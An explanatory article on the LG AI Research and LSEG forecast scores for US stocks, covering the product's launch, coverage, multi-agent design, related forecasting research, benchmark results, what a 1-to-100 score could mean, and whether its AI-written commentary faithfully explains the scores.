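# The LG AI Research and LSEG forecast scores for US stocks

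## What are the forecast scores, and how did they come to market?

The AI-Powered Equity Forecast Score (AEFS), or forecast score for short, is a forecast, on a scale from 1 to 100, of which way the price of a US stock will move over the next four weeks. LG AI Research, the artificial intelligence laboratory of South Korea's LG Group, produces new scores for more than 5,000 stocks every trading day. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), a British company that runs markets and sells financial data, distributes the scores to professional investors. Each score comes with a short AI-written commentary on the factors behind it. The two companies presented the product in London in September 2025. In 2026, LG AI Research signed two further agreements, one with LSEG and a Korean broker to bring the scores to private investors, and one with a Korean data company to extend them to Korean stocks.

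### What a customer receives

A score above 50 points to a rise and a score below 50 to a fall, according to LSEG's *AI-Powered Equity Forecast Score*, a 2026 fact sheet for buyers. The companies have not been consistent about a score of exactly 50. *LG Launches 'EXAONE Business Intelligence' to Transform Global Financial Markets* (2025), LG AI Research's press release for the launch, treats it as a forecast of decline, while *How AI Sees Through Companies*, the laboratory's longest account of the system, treats it as neutral. The difference matters only to someone writing a trading rule that uses 50 as a cutoff.

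A score is better read as a grade than as a percentage, with higher scores more favourable. A score of 92 does not mean a forecast gain of 92 percent or a 92 percent chance of a gain. In LG's own tests on past data, fewer than 60 percent of the highest-scoring stocks went up. LG AI Research offers two samples, a 92 for the software company Palantir and a 12 for the small drug developer Kezar Life Sciences, and reports that both prices moved as forecast over the following four weeks. LG picked the pair from thousands of candidates when it already knew the outcomes, so they show the product's format but are not evidence of its accuracy.

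Work on each day's scores starts when the US market closes at 4 p.m. New York time, and customers receive them at about 4:30 a.m., five hours before it reopens. Each forecast covers four weeks, or about 20 trading days, so Tuesday's score for a stock shares 19 of its 20 days with Monday's. Scoring 5,000 stocks on about 250 trading days a year produces about 1.25 million scores, but because of this overlap, far fewer are independent predictions.

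An LG language model writes the commentary, which names factors behind a score, such as the company's earnings or the tone of news about it. It is unclear how often customers receive new commentary. When the companies presented the service in Seoul in November 2025, The Korea Times (2025) reported that scores were daily but commentary was only weekly. LG's own descriptions, including LG AI Research's July 2026 statement, pair each day's scores with commentary. If commentary is weekly, a score could drop from 60 to 40 midweek while customers still had the text explaining the 60.

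LG also scores whole sectors and industries, down to the third level of LSEG's classification of companies by line of business. These scores suit fund managers who decide how much to invest in an industry, such as semiconductors, before picking companies within it.

Customers receive the scores as a data file, sent to their server by secure file transfer, and process it with their own software, so they need databases and staff to run them. LSEG intends the scores for fund companies, quantitative researchers, risk managers and market strategists. A private investor would need an intermediary, such as the Korean broker Kiwoom Securities, which agreed in April 2026 to put the scores on its trading platform, according to UPI's *LG joins with London Stock Exchange Group to develop AI services* (2026).

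### Returns, benchmarks and the trouble with forecasting prices

A return is the gain on an investment as a percentage of its starting value, dividends included. A share that costs $50, pays a dividend of 50 cents and is worth $51.50 four weeks later has returned 4 percent. Investors compare returns with a benchmark to see how the investment did against what the money could have earned elsewhere. The two companies mostly use SPY, a large exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade like a stock) that follows the main index of 500 large US companies. If SPY gained 3 percent over the same four weeks, the share had an excess return of one percentage point. LSEG's best-known performance figure is an excess return of 20.56 percentage points in 2025, before costs, when a portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring stocks returned 36.92 percent and SPY returned 16.36 percent.

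A high score does not imply excess return. If a stock with a score of 70 rises by 1 percent while SPY rises by 3 percent, the forecast may be right about direction, but its user would have earned more by holding SPY.

Much of the evidence for the scores comes from backtests, which apply a forecasting method to past data, date by date, to measure how well it would have done. LG's main backtests cover 2020 to 2024, before the product was on the market. A backtest is fair only if the method uses no information that became known after the date of each forecast. Using such information is called look-ahead bias.

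The system combines two kinds of AI. A time-series model forecasts a quantity's future values from its past values, such as next summer's air-conditioner sales from the past five years of monthly sales. LG's time-series model is EXAONE Forecast. 황 (2026) writes in *LG '엑사원', 산업 데이터 예측 세계 1위⋯구글·알리바바 제쳐*, a Korean news report, that LG Electronics and LG Energy Solution have applied it to product demand and raw-material prices, and that the stock forecasting service also uses it. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and a good one can summarise a company's annual report or draft a paragraph about it. LG's family of language models is called EXAONE. Together, the two kinds of model can handle both numbers, such as prices and economic indicators, and text, such as news and company filings.

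Stock prices are a much harder target than air conditioners, because prices react to forecasts. Suppose a public filing made it clear that a $100 share would be worth $110 in four weeks. Investors would buy it immediately and push the price towards $110, leaving little of the gain for anyone who acted later. Public information is therefore largely in the price already, and the next price moves come mostly from news that nobody has yet. Economists call the strong version of this idea the efficient-market hypothesis.

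A stock might have an expected return of 10 percent a year and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely returns scatter) of 40 percentage points, which is not unusual for a single company. A year has 13 four-week periods, so the expected gain over one of them is roughly 0.8 percent. The standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of time, to 40/√13, or about 11 points. If returns follow a bell curve, the stock has about a 53 percent chance of rising over four weeks. LG AI Research also says that predicting direction four weeks ahead is typically no better than a coin toss.

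Markets are probably not perfectly efficient, though. Prices reflect information because people read it, and hardly anyone reads about some companies, especially nano-caps, listed companies whose shares are often worth less than $50 million in total. LG includes them, which The Korea Times called rare in the industry. At the Seoul presentation, Lee Hwa-young, who leads business development at LG AI Research, said that a few hundred human analysts might report on the 500 largest companies once a quarter, whereas the system goes through 5,000 companies a day.

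This is a reasonable argument about where machine reading could help. But the shares that analysts ignore usually cost the most to trade, because few change hands. The forecasts would also become less useful if LSEG sold them widely. If many customers receive the same high score at 4:30 in the morning and buy at the opening bell, their orders push up the price before most of them have bought.

### Why the two companies wanted the deal

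LG Group set up LG AI Research, which is not publicly listed, in 2020. According to LSEG, the laboratory has 300 scientists. Much of its early forecasting work was for sister companies. It modelled market demand for LG Electronics, the component maker LG Innotek and LG Household & Health Care. It also forecast the price of lithium. The laboratory then moved towards finance. In 2022 it earned a top placement in M6, a financial forecasting competition. In November 2023 it and the investment technology firm Qraft listed LQAI, a US exchange-traded fund that uses LG's forecasting technology to help choose its stocks.

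LG lacked a way to sell forecasts to institutions around the world, and LSEG had one. LSEG employs more than 26,000 people, operates in 65 countries and already supplies banks and fund managers with prices, news and company data. It provides the data for the forecasts and sells them, while LG AI Research builds and runs the models. Arman Sahovic, who heads part of LSEG's business in Asia, said in Seoul that LSEG has the raw data and infrastructure and LG has the "intellectual capital".

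LG was motivated partly by money. Lim Woo-hyung, the laboratory's co-head, called the deal the official start of earning revenue from AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *LSEG Launches Data Products Powered by Exaone-BI*. LG also wanted prestige, and presented the service as the first cooperation between South Korea and the United Kingdom on AI in finance. Both governments took an interest. *South Korea's LG AI unveils financial AI agent* (Yoo, 2025) places the launch in the context of South Korea's effort to catch up with the United States and China.

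LSEG sells data, and working with a partner like LG gives it another product made from data it already owns, without having to build the models. In its published AI strategy, LSEG presents itself as the supplier of trusted data for other firms' AI. It calls its approach to partnerships "model-agnostic", meaning that it does not tie itself to any one developer's models.

LSEG could have tried to build such a system itself, since its research unit StarMine already has machine-learning models. Sanghi's *Enhancing forecast availability using machine-learning-driven earnings and revenue models* describes these models, which forecast the earnings and revenue that companies will report. The LG system forecasts the share price, which is harder for the reasons above, and adds a written explanation.

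### From announcement to service

The partnership became public in July 2025, when Sahovic spoke at an LG event in Korea. On 1 September Douglas Alexander, then the British minister for trade policy, visited the laboratory in Seoul, where LG showed him the project. Asia Business Daily's *UK Minister of State Visits LG AI Research Institute* (2025) reports that the companies planned a formal launch in London later that month.

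The ceremony at the London Stock Exchange on 19 September 2025 was for EXAONE Business Intelligence (EXAONE-BI), the LG system of four cooperating AI agents that produces the scores and the commentary. An English press release on 22 September called the event a commercial launch. The service was live by 18 November, when the companies presented it to Korean financial institutions at the British Embassy in Seoul, but institutional clients were still trying it out. Digital Watch's *LSEG data and LG’s EXAONE model combine in new AI-driven stock prediction* reported that the pilots were in the United States, Europe, Japan and Korea.

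A third date comes from *AI가 주가 흐름 예측”…LG, 코스콤과 AI 개발 ‘맞손’* (NewsTomato, 2026), a Korean news report from July 2026. According to the report, LG and LSEG unveiled a commercial version in September 2025 and formally launched the scores in February 2026. The dates are consistent if the companies unveiled the product in September, ran trials through the autumn and winter, and began regular sales in February. LSEG was offering the scores to investors worldwide by April, according to *LG AI, LSEG, Kiwoom roll out AI that explains stock picks* (Jo, 2026).

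The timing of the launch affects how much readers can rely on the performance figures. By early December 2026, the scores had been on the market for less than 15 months, even counting from the September 2025 ceremony. LSEG's portfolio result for 2025 starts in January, more than eight months before the ceremony, so most of it covers a period when the product was not yet on sale.

### How many stocks the scores cover

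Until early 2026, the companies' figures for the number of stocks covered roughly agreed. The press release gave more than 5,000 US stocks, and LSEG's fact sheet gave about 5,000, from companies of every size. Digital Watch wrote of 5,000 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, which must be a mistake, because Kezar Life Sciences, one of LG's two samples, was listed on Nasdaq.

In July 2026, LG AI Research signed an agreement with KOSCOM, a Korean financial technology company that supplies market data, to build a version for Korean stocks. Since then, LG has cited a combined total of about 8,000 Korean and US stocks, of which about 2,500 are Korean. That leaves roughly 5,500 US stocks, but this is weak evidence that US coverage has grown. If LG rounded the total to the nearest thousand, the true total could be anywhere between 7,500 and 8,500, and the number of US stocks between about 5,000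 and 6,000. "More than 5,000" is therefore still the safest description of US coverage.

It is also uncertain when the Korean scores began. LG's July statement describes, in the present tense, daily analysis of all 8,000 stocks, but it also announces an agreement to develop the Korean service. 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원·코스콤, 한국 주식시장 예측 AI 서비스 구축*, repeats the total but describes the daily analysis of the 2,500 Korean stocks as still to come. The Korean analysis seems to have been running by 11 September. 박 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 국민연금 1400조 굴릴 'AI 투자비서' 개발*, reports daily scores for about 8,000 stocks and lists KOSCOM, LSEG and Kiwoom among the companies whose services already use EXAONE-BI.

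### Was it the world's first?

LG introduced EXAONE-BI as the world's first financial AI agent to carry out analysis, forecasting and report writing with no human involved. An agent here is an AI system that works through a task of many steps on its own. LG's claim concerns the whole process from data to written report. Machines had already been choosing stocks for years. In October 2017, for example, the company EquBot launched AIEQ, a US fund that selected its stocks with the help of IBM's Watson software. AIEQ did not supply customers with a written report on each of thousands of companies.

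LG's own LQAI is a more awkward precedent. LQAI changes its holdings every four weeks, and an automatic report explains the changes. LG AI Research shows the report for September 2024 and writes that AI runs the whole process, from the choice of stocks to the finished text, with "no human intervention required". LG described EXAONE-BI in almost the same way a year later, when it claimed a world first. EXAONE-BI does differ from LQAI, because it covers thousands of stocks daily and sells its forecasts as data, whereas LQAI deals only with large companies and only every four weeks. But that is a difference of scale, and LG's claim was about autonomy. In the press release, LG concedes that other financial AI services exist and says they are often less accurate or limited to summarising, but it names none of them and gives no figures for comparison.

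Todd Hartmann, who runs LSEG's data and feeds business, suggested in remarks carried by Asia Business Daily that a process run by AI alone addresses the "black box" problem of earlier financial AI, in which users cannot see how a system reaches its results. Removing people from a process does not make it more transparent. Only the product's commentary could solve that problem, and only if it gives the factors that actually produced the score.

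## How does the system turn data and news into a score?

Whether the commentary gives the real reasons for a score depends on how the system produces that score, which LG has only partly explained. It has published the order of the steps, the kinds of data used and the names of the main AI agents, but not the calculations. Papers from LG AI Research show how its scientists combine news with numbers, but EXAONE Forecast is the only forecasting model in those papers or LG's announcements that is reported to be part of the stock service.

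### One stock, one night

Suppose a fire has stopped production at a factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. LG AI Research uses such a fire as an example of news that matters far more to one company than to another. When trading ends in New York at 4 p.m., the system collects the day's data on Nvidia, including the closing price, any new filings and the articles about the fire. It selects the inputs and forecasting models most relevant to Nvidia, forecasts how the stock will perform over four weeks, converts the forecast into a score and writes the commentary. It then runs automatic checks and redoes any text that fails them. Customers receive the result by about 4:30 a.m.

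That leaves twelve and a half hours for about 5,000 stocks. If the system processed them one at a time, it would have nine seconds to do the reading, writing and checking for each, so it almost certainly processes many at once. It can also share some of the work between companies, since it needs to read an inflation report only once.

The schedule limits which news a score can reflect. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, normally announces its interest-rate decisions at 2 p.m., in time for the next morning's scores. The monthly US inflation figures usually come out at 8:30 a.m., four hours after delivery, and many companies report their earnings between delivery and the start of trading. On such mornings, the scores are already out of date when the market opens. LG has not said how late in the night the system stops taking in news.

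It is also unclear which price the four-week forecast starts from. Suppose Nvidia closes at $200, the fire breaks out that evening, and the share opens at $190 and is still at $190 four weeks later. A low score correctly forecast a 5 percent fall if the change is measured from the close, but there was no change from the opening price, which is the first at which most customers could act on the score.

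### What the system reads

The numerical inputs are share prices and related trading data, economic indicators, and variables that LG calculates from the raw figures. A typical calculated variable would be a stock's gain over the past month. The text comes from news coverage, quarterly earnings releases, company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and government publications, including inflation reports and statements from the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. LG lists four types of filing: annual reports (10-K), quarterly reports (10-Q), notices of important events (8-K) and registration documents for companies that plan to sell shares to the public (S-1).

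*The AI that solves the market*, a customer story from Weights & Biases, whose software LG uses to develop its models, reports that the system processes more than 5,000 articles a day. The story is mainly about the LQAI fund, so the stock service may process more. But 5,000 articles would be only about one per stock, and coverage is very uneven. A company like Nvidia can appear in hundreds of articles in a day, while many nano-caps appear in none. On most days, the forecast for a company with little coverage must therefore rely on its price history, old filings and data about the wider economy. The case for using a machine to read about companies that analysts ignore is strongest on the few days when such a company publishes something.

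For companies with plenty of news, the harder task is deciding what is relevant. The fire at TSMC would be critical for Nvidia, which earns most of its money from data-centre chips, but LG expects it to have little short-term effect on Microsoft, which earns most of its money from software and cloud services. News about the market share of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, matters to Microsoft but, in LG's view, hardly at all to Nvidia. Both companies belong to the information technology sector, so sorting news by sector would not separate them. Some classifications are finer, such as LSEG's, which has 154 industries, and S&P Global's, which has 163.

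A company's industry is only a rough guide to how news will affect it. Microsoft buys large numbers of Nvidia's chips, so a long shortage would eventually slow its cloud business, and disappointing demand for Copilot could lead it to order fewer chips. These indirect effects may be small over four weeks, but share prices can react as soon as investors anticipate them. LG says its agents consider each company's characteristics as well as its industry, but it has not published the rules or model that does this for stocks.

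### Three accounts of the four agents

LG divides the work among four main agents and others that it does not name. The engine behind them is GanphA, also called EXAONE-GanphA, which LG describes as its agent for analysing companies. Weights & Biases describes it as a modular framework and says it also makes the decisions for LQAI. LG turned this engine into a product called EXAONE-BI.

The launch press release and *How AI Sees Through Companies*, LG's own article about the system, describe different divisions of labour among the agents. The customer story mostly follows the press release, but in more technical language.

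| Agent | Press release, September 2025 | LG's article | Weights & Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Collects news, company disclosures and economic indicators, and puts them in context | Writes the report that explains the result | Finds relevant themes and sentiment in the news |
| Economist | Forecasts from the Journalist's material | Collects the outside data and makes the four-week forecast | Forecasts with time-series models and outside variables |
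| Analyst | Finds the key factors and warning signs, and explains them in plain language | Combines the forecasts with internal metrics to find key factors and possible anomalies | Turns numerical results into written explanations and models scenarios |
| Decision-Maker | Compares the findings and several scenarios, and produces the final score | Weighs scenarios and produces the score | Turns the findings into decisions by ranking, optimisation and simulated feedback |

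In every account, the Economist makes the forecast and the Decision-Maker acts on the findings, but the accounts differ on which agent gathers the data and which one writes. Asia Business Daily's launch report followed LG's announcement, so it predictably described the agents in the same way as the press release. LG may have reorganised the system between accounts, or someone may have mixed up the roles.

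The difference affects what the commentary can explain. In the press release, the Analyst explains the key factors before the Decision-Maker compares scenarios and sets the score, so its explanation could miss whatever changed in the last step. In LG's article, the Journalist writes after the score is set, so it can describe the whole process, but it could also produce plausible reasons for a score it was given.

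It is also unclear how much of this work language models do. An agent could be a language model instructed to act as an economist, or a conventional forecasting program with a language model added. Weights & Biases says that EXAONE 3.5, a language model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), is at the core of LG's forecasting and works alongside other EXAONE models. LG has not said which version currently processes the news for the stock scores.

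### Data that arrive at different speeds

A forecast for Nvidia has to combine daily prices, monthly inflation figures and quarterly earnings. Weights & Biases says that LG uses "mixed frequency" methods for this, without giving details. The simplest such method repeats the last known figure until a new one arrives. Another fills in the days between two figures by drawing a straight line between them. A third handles slow and fast data in separate parts of the model and combines them later.

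The straight-line method can cause look-ahead bias. Suppose that US oil inventories are 420 million barrels one Wednesday and 430 million the next. A straight line gives 424 million for the Friday in between, but nobody knew the second figure that Friday, so a historical test that used 424 million would give the model early information about the rise. Repeating 420 million until the new figure came out would avoid this. Earnings create a similar problem, because a company may report its results for the quarter to March only in late April. A fair test has to use the date the figures became public, not the date the quarter ended.

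LG also uses ensemble learning, which means combining the forecasts of several models. If one model forecasts a gain of 4 percent, another a gain of 1 percent and a third a loss of 2 percent, their average is a gain of 1 percent. Averaging helps because the models' mistakes partly cancel out, and it helps more when the mistakes are less similar. If each of *n* models has errors with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, then the standard deviation of the average's error is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

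If four models have unrelated errors, the formula gives σ/2, so averaging halves the typical error. In stock forecasting, however, the errors are closely related because all the models miss the same unexpected news. Suppose σ is 11 percentage points, roughly the four-week standard deviation of the single stock in the earlier example, and ρ is 0.9. Averaging four models then reduces the error only to about 10.6 points. An ensemble can make forecasts steadier, but it adds no information beyond what its individual models already contain.

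A system can also choose one model for each case instead of averaging them all. *TimeRouter* (2026), which does not come from LG, trains a small classifier to estimate which of several forecasting models will do best on a particular input. LG's description of its agents choosing "the most relevant inputs and predictive models" suggests a similar approach. It is unclear from this description whether a language model makes the choice, whether past errors determine it, or how often it changes.

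### How text can steer a forecast

*Rethinking Multimodal Fusion for Time Series* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20,000 experiments by LG's researchers on using text, such as news, in forecasts, with various datasets and models. Models that turned the text into numbers and simply added them to the other inputs often did worse than models that used no text. The researchers blame irrelevant information in the text. Methods that restricted the text's influence did consistently better than simple addition. The researchers' own method, the Controlled Fusion Adapter, passes the text through a narrow filter before it reaches the forecast and leaves the time-series model unchanged.

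*Adaptive Information Routing for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes another LG method, AIR, which instead uses text to decide how the model should combine its numerical inputs. LG's researchers presented an earlier version in 2024, before the stock service launched. They tested AIR on oil prices and exchange rates, not stocks, but used news from LSEG and the same four-week horizon as the forecast score.

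AIR first uses a language model to summarise thousands of articles in a paragraph each and discard those unrelated to what it is forecasting. From each day's summaries, the model picks the events likely to have the most influence and gives a reason for each choice. It then uses the events of the past 20 days to write a "key driver", which explains recent price changes, and an "outlook", which predicts what will happen next. For Nvidia, the key driver might describe the fire at TSMC and the outlook might predict a shortage of chips. Another model converts each text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning.

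The next step changes the time-series model itself. A basic layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs *x* by a table of fixed weights *W* to produce its outputs: *y* = *Wx*. AIR replaces *W* with two tables, *A* and *B*, and puts a set of adjustable weights *w* between them:

*y* = *B* · diag(*w*) · *A* · *x*

Table *A* sends the inputs along several paths, *w* sets the strength of each path, and *B* combines the paths into the outputs. The network learns *A* and *B* in training, and they stay the same from day to day. The weights *w* always add up to 1 and come from the text, so the same prices can lead to different forecasts when the news is different.

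In a made-up example with two paths, the first follows the recent trend in Nvidia's share price and predicts a gain of 2 percent. The second responds to signs of supply trouble and predicts a loss of 4 percent. On a quiet day, the text might give the paths weights of 0.75 and 0.25, for a forecast of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4, a gain of 0.5 percent. After the fire, the weights might be reversed, for a forecast of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 4, a loss of 2.5 percent. Real networks have many more paths, and few have a meaning a person could name.

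AIR derives a pattern of weights from the text, then replaces it with the nearest pattern from a limited collection that it learned in training. Two differently worded reports of a factory fire may therefore have exactly the same effect. This replacement step improved accuracy almost as much as the text did. With TSMixer, one of the models in the study, using the text-based weights without replacement reduced the error by an average of about 18 percent, and adding the replacement step removed about 16 percent of the remaining error.

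Seo and colleagues applied AIR to four existing time-series models and tested each on seven series: two oil prices, the US dollar index and four exchange rates. They retrained the models every two weeks from 2022 through 2024. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. The last column below is calculated from their error figures for 2024 alone.

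| Time-series model | Average reduction in squared error with AIR, 2022–2024 | The same, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| TSMixer | 32% | 24% |
| TCN | 38% | 32% |
| iTransformer | 23% | 24% |
| TimeXer | 17% | 12% |

The results for 2024 deserve more weight than those for the full period. A language model that summarises the news of March 2022 may have been trained on text about what happened to the price of oil in April 2022, so its "outlook" could contain hindsight. For this reason, Seo and colleagues used only 2024 when they compared language models that made the forecasts directly, but their main AIR results cover all three years. The improvement persists in 2024, though it is smaller for three of the four models.

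Three language models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and LG's own EXAONE 3.5, each received the same two texts and forecast the seven series. TimeXer, which used no text, had a lower error than all three on every series. An earlier method that adds a separate text-based forecast to the numerical one increased the error in 27 of 28 cases. Both results support LG's practice of leaving the numerical forecast to a time-series model and giving text a limited role.

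These results are weaker evidence of how much money a forecast could make. A 32 percent reduction in squared error means the typical miss is about 18 percent smaller, and a forecast can come closer to the actual price without getting the direction right more often. The comparison also leaves out the simplest forecast, that the price will stay where it is, which is known to be hard to beat for exchange rates. The researchers used the straight-line method to turn weekly oil data into daily data, and they do not describe any step to exclude figures that were not yet published. Using such figures would have helped the models both with and without AIR, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it could make all the oil forecasts look better than they would have been at the time.

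Stocks would be a harder test for AIR than oil or the dollar, which are constantly in the news. AIR would have no news to analyze for a nano-cap stock that had no articles for a month. AIR is a reasonable guide to how the stock system might work because the two share a laboratory, a news supplier and a four-week horizon, but neither LG nor LSEG has said that AIR is part of the stock system.

### EXAONE Forecast and EXAONE Finance

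EXAONE Forecast, by contrast, has a reported role in the stock service, which 황 (2026) mentioned again in *LG, 산업 현장 파고드는 '전문가 AI' 공개⋯자율공장 정조준* in September after an LG event in Seoul. It is a foundation model, meaning that LG trained it once on a very broad collection of data to forecast many different things. According to The Investor, it can work on data from finance, energy, manufacturing and healthcare, so LG does not have to build a new model for each field.

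LG trained the model on simulated data. Asia Business Daily's *LG’s ‘EXAONE’ Tops Global Industry-Specialized AI for Tabular and Time Series Data* puts the amount at two trillion time series, though it may mean two trillion individual values, which would already be a very large collection. A model that has never seen real prices cannot have memorized what a particular stock did in 2022, so historical tests of it are easier to trust. But such a model learns only the kinds of pattern that its designers put into the simulation.

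In August 2026 LG announced that EXAONE Forecast had come first in the zero-shot category of GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark developed by the software company Salesforce. Models in this category have to forecast unfamiliar data without further training. EXAONE Forecast also came second in a category for agentic AI. In time-series research, that term usually refers to systems that select or combine several forecasting models, although Asia Business Daily describes the category as a measure of work automation.

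Coming first on GIFT-Eval is an achievement, but mostly in forecasting things other than share prices. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) describes a benchmark of 23 datasets, with more than 144,000 time series and 177 million data points. Economics and finance together make up only one of its seven fields. *One-Embedding-Fits-All* (2025) lists the others as energy, healthcare, transport, nature, sales, and web and cloud computing. A good model can learn how electricity use varies with the time of day and the season, but share prices have few patterns of that kind. The August news reports give the model's rank but not how far ahead of the others it was.

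A newer benchmark, FinVerse, tests financial forecasting specifically. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), it contains 116,897 financial series, and its developers used it to compare 43 public foundation models. They found that models that ranked high on general benchmarks were not necessarily useful for financial forecasts. EXAONE Forecast's first place on GIFT-Eval is therefore weak evidence that it forecasts stocks well.

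LG has a separate model for finance, EXAONE Finance, which was the subject of a paper in September 2026. SnipVote's *EXAONE Finance ranks first across three FinVerse evaluation tiers* (2026), an entry in a digest of AI-written summaries, reports the result in its title. According to the summaries, the model doesn't use attention, the technique by which most modern language models compare every part of their input with every other part. With attention, 250 trading days require about 62,500 comparisons, and ten years of data, or 2,500 days, would require 6.25 million. EXAONE Finance needs only about ten times as much computation for ten times as much data. The saving also applies to the number of series that the model handles together, which would help anyone forecasting thousands of related stocks at once.

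First place in three parts of a financial benchmark is more relevant to the forecast scores than first place on GIFT-Eval. But the SnipVote entry doesn't include the margin over other models or any trading results. It also doesn't connect EXAONE Finance with the stock service, and neither LG nor LSEG has announced that the service uses the model.

The model that produces today's scores may not be the one behind the published results. LG's main historical tests of the scores end in 2024, and LSEG's portfolio result is for 2025. The reports that LG uses EXAONE Forecast in the service date from August and September 2026 and do not include a start date. If LG replaces a model, customers need to know when, because the old model's good record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

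### What could a number from 1 to 100 mean?

The last step, from forecast to score, is the least documented. The press release describes the score as a signal that predicts four-week returns, but neither it nor LSEG's fact sheet gives a formula. S&P Global, which sells a competing stock score, outlines its own calculation from raw data to final score in *3AI Forecasting Methodology*.

A score could give the probability that a stock will rise, or it could rank the stock against all the others. The table compares the two kinds of score for five imaginary stocks, in a month when the model's forecasts are low for the whole market and in a month when they are high. The rank score depends only on the order of the stocks, with the best at 90 and the worst at 10.

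| Stock | Chance of a rise, weak month | Chance of a rise, strong month | Rank score in both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 62% | 90 |
| B | 46% | 60% | 70 |
| C | 44% | 58% | 50 |
| D | 41% | 55% | 30 |
| E | 38% | 52% | 10 |

In the weak month, a probability score would put all five stocks below 50, and an investor who relied on it might buy none of them. A rank score would give stock A a 90, although the model predicts that it will fall. In the strong month, stock E would score 52 by probability and 10 by rank. A rank helps a fund manager who has to own shares choose the best available, but it doesn't show whether this is a good month to own shares.

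The forecast score is not a literal probability, since fewer than 60 percent of the highest-scoring stocks rose in LG's historical test. A ranking fits better with the customer story, in which the Decision-Maker uses "algorithmic ranking", but that description also covers tasks such as managing a supply chain, so it may not refer to the scores. A pure ranking would conflict with the official meaning of 50, because about half of all stocks would score below 50 every day, even when the model predicted that nearly all of them would rise. LG could avoid this by ranking the stocks predicted to rise from 51 to 100 and those predicted to fall from 1 to 50.

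The score could also reflect the size of the expected return, which can be positive even when the stock will probably fall. For example, the stock of a small drug company awaiting a trial result might have a 45 percent chance of gaining 30 percent and a 55 percent chance of losing 10 percent. A score based on the probability of a rise would be 45. But the expected return is 0.45 × 30 − 0.55 × 10, a gain of 8 percent, which would justify a score well above 50. A language model could also choose the score directly after reading the forecasts and scenarios. In that case there might be no exact formula to publish, and the same evidence could receive a slightly different score on a second run.

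Customers can use their own data to narrow down how the scores are calculated. If the scores are a simple ranking of 5,000 stocks, about 50 stocks should have each score every day, and the average score should always be close to 50.5. If the average falls when the outlook for the whole market gets worse, the scores also include a forecast for the market. In that case, a customer who buys only stocks with high scores may hold many stocks in some months and hardly any in others.

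## Does the commentary show why a stock got its score?

LG and LSEG market the commentary as a solution to the "black box" problem of financial AI. Young Choi, a director of business development at LG AI Research, told Weights & Biases more cautiously that plain-language explanations can "potentially" solve the problem. The agreement with the broker Kiwoom gave the idea a label for private investors, "Explainable AI Investing". Asia Business Daily's *First “Explainable AI Investing” Service Commercialized in Korea* describes EXAONE-BI as a system that produces a score and also explains the "why?" behind it.

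Neither company has published a test of whether the commentary gives the real reasons for a score. LG has described its quality checks, but they cover only whether the text is informative, accurate and well supported.

### Convincing reasons and real ones

Researchers call an explanation plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it identifies what produced the result. Suppose Nvidia's score drops from 60 to 35 on the night of the fire at TSMC, and the commentary gives the fire as the reason. Most investors would accept that, but the model may have lowered the score because Nvidia's shares had risen 30 percent in a month, and it had learned in training to predict a fall after such a rise. In that case the explanation would be plausible but not faithful, even though what it said about the fire was accurate.

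A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing. If a stock got its score because its recent prices resembled a pattern in the model's training data, a faithful commentary might contain little more than that. Few customers would pay for it, so a company that sells commentary has a commercial reason to prefer a more convincing explanation, even if it is less faithful.

The difference matters most when the system has made a mistake. If a company splits each of its shares in two, the price halves overnight, although investors lose nothing. A system that missed the split would register a 50 percent crash and might give the stock a score of 15. A faithful commentary would mention the crash, and a reader who knew about the split would ignore the score. A merely plausible commentary might instead cite weak demand in the industry, and the reader could confirm that demand was weak and sell the stock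 without noticing the error.

LSEG suggests that customers use the explanations to validate investment decisions and strengthen their compliance procedures. In the split example, the plausible text would put a false reason in the customer's records.

### What does the writer know about the forecast?

LSEG comes closest to promising a faithful explanation in its fact sheet, where it says the commentary covers the factors behind each score, "including the data used and how it was interpreted". To provide such an explanation, the agent that writes the commentary needs to know how much each input affected the forecast.

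LG's accounts differ on whether the commentary is written before or after the final score is set. A Miami Herald report from April 2026 says before, but it doesn't settle the matter. Even if the commentary is written last, its explanation of the score can only be a guess if it is based only on the news, the forecast and the score.

None of the published descriptions mentions measuring how much each input influenced the score. In the press release, LG AI Research says the Analyst's job is to find factors that "could impact individual stocks". A factory fire could affect Nvidia's stock without having affected the forecast. Weights & Biases writes that the Analyst turns "numerical outputs into structured narratives", but a numerical output doesn't include the reasons for it. The same page attributes "dynamic variable interaction analysis" to the Economist. This might measure influence, but the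 page doesn't define the term or connect it with the commentary.

Some scores need no such measurement. LSEG also sells Stock Reports Plus, which rates companies from 1 to 10 on six equally weighted components, including earnings, risk and price momentum. Suppose five components are at 6 and momentum falls from 9 to 3. Before any further scaling, the average drops from 6.5 to 5.5, and the components show that momentum caused the whole change. A neural network has no such list of components, so someone has to measure the influence of its inputs by experiment.

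LG could do this. In the earlier made-up example of its AIR method, news of the fire changed the model's weights and turned a forecast gain of 0.5 percent into a loss of 2.5 percent. Running the model with both sets of weights would show that the news lowered the forecast by three percentage points, and a writer given this figure could report it. But AIR's "key driver" text comes from the news before the model makes its forecast. If LG reused such text as commentary, customers would learn what the model had been given but not how it affected the forecast.

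### How LG checks the text

LG's main concern in quality control is hallucination, meaning made-up information that a language model outputs as fact. LG AI Research says both the scores and the commentary go through several stages of evaluation, but it lists the checks only for the commentary.

The first check is whether the text contains enough information. After the fire at TSMC, this check should reject a draft that merely called Nvidia's outlook difficult. The second looks for invented facts, such as a cancelled product launch that appears in no source. The third is whether the text shows an accurate understanding of the company, so a draft that treated Nvidia as the owner of the factory should fail. The last is whether the text supports its claims with appropriate evidence. A forecast of lower sales would need evidence such as a report on how long production will stop. If a draft fails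 any check, the system sends the evaluation back and generates a new version, repeating this until the text meets LG's internal standards.

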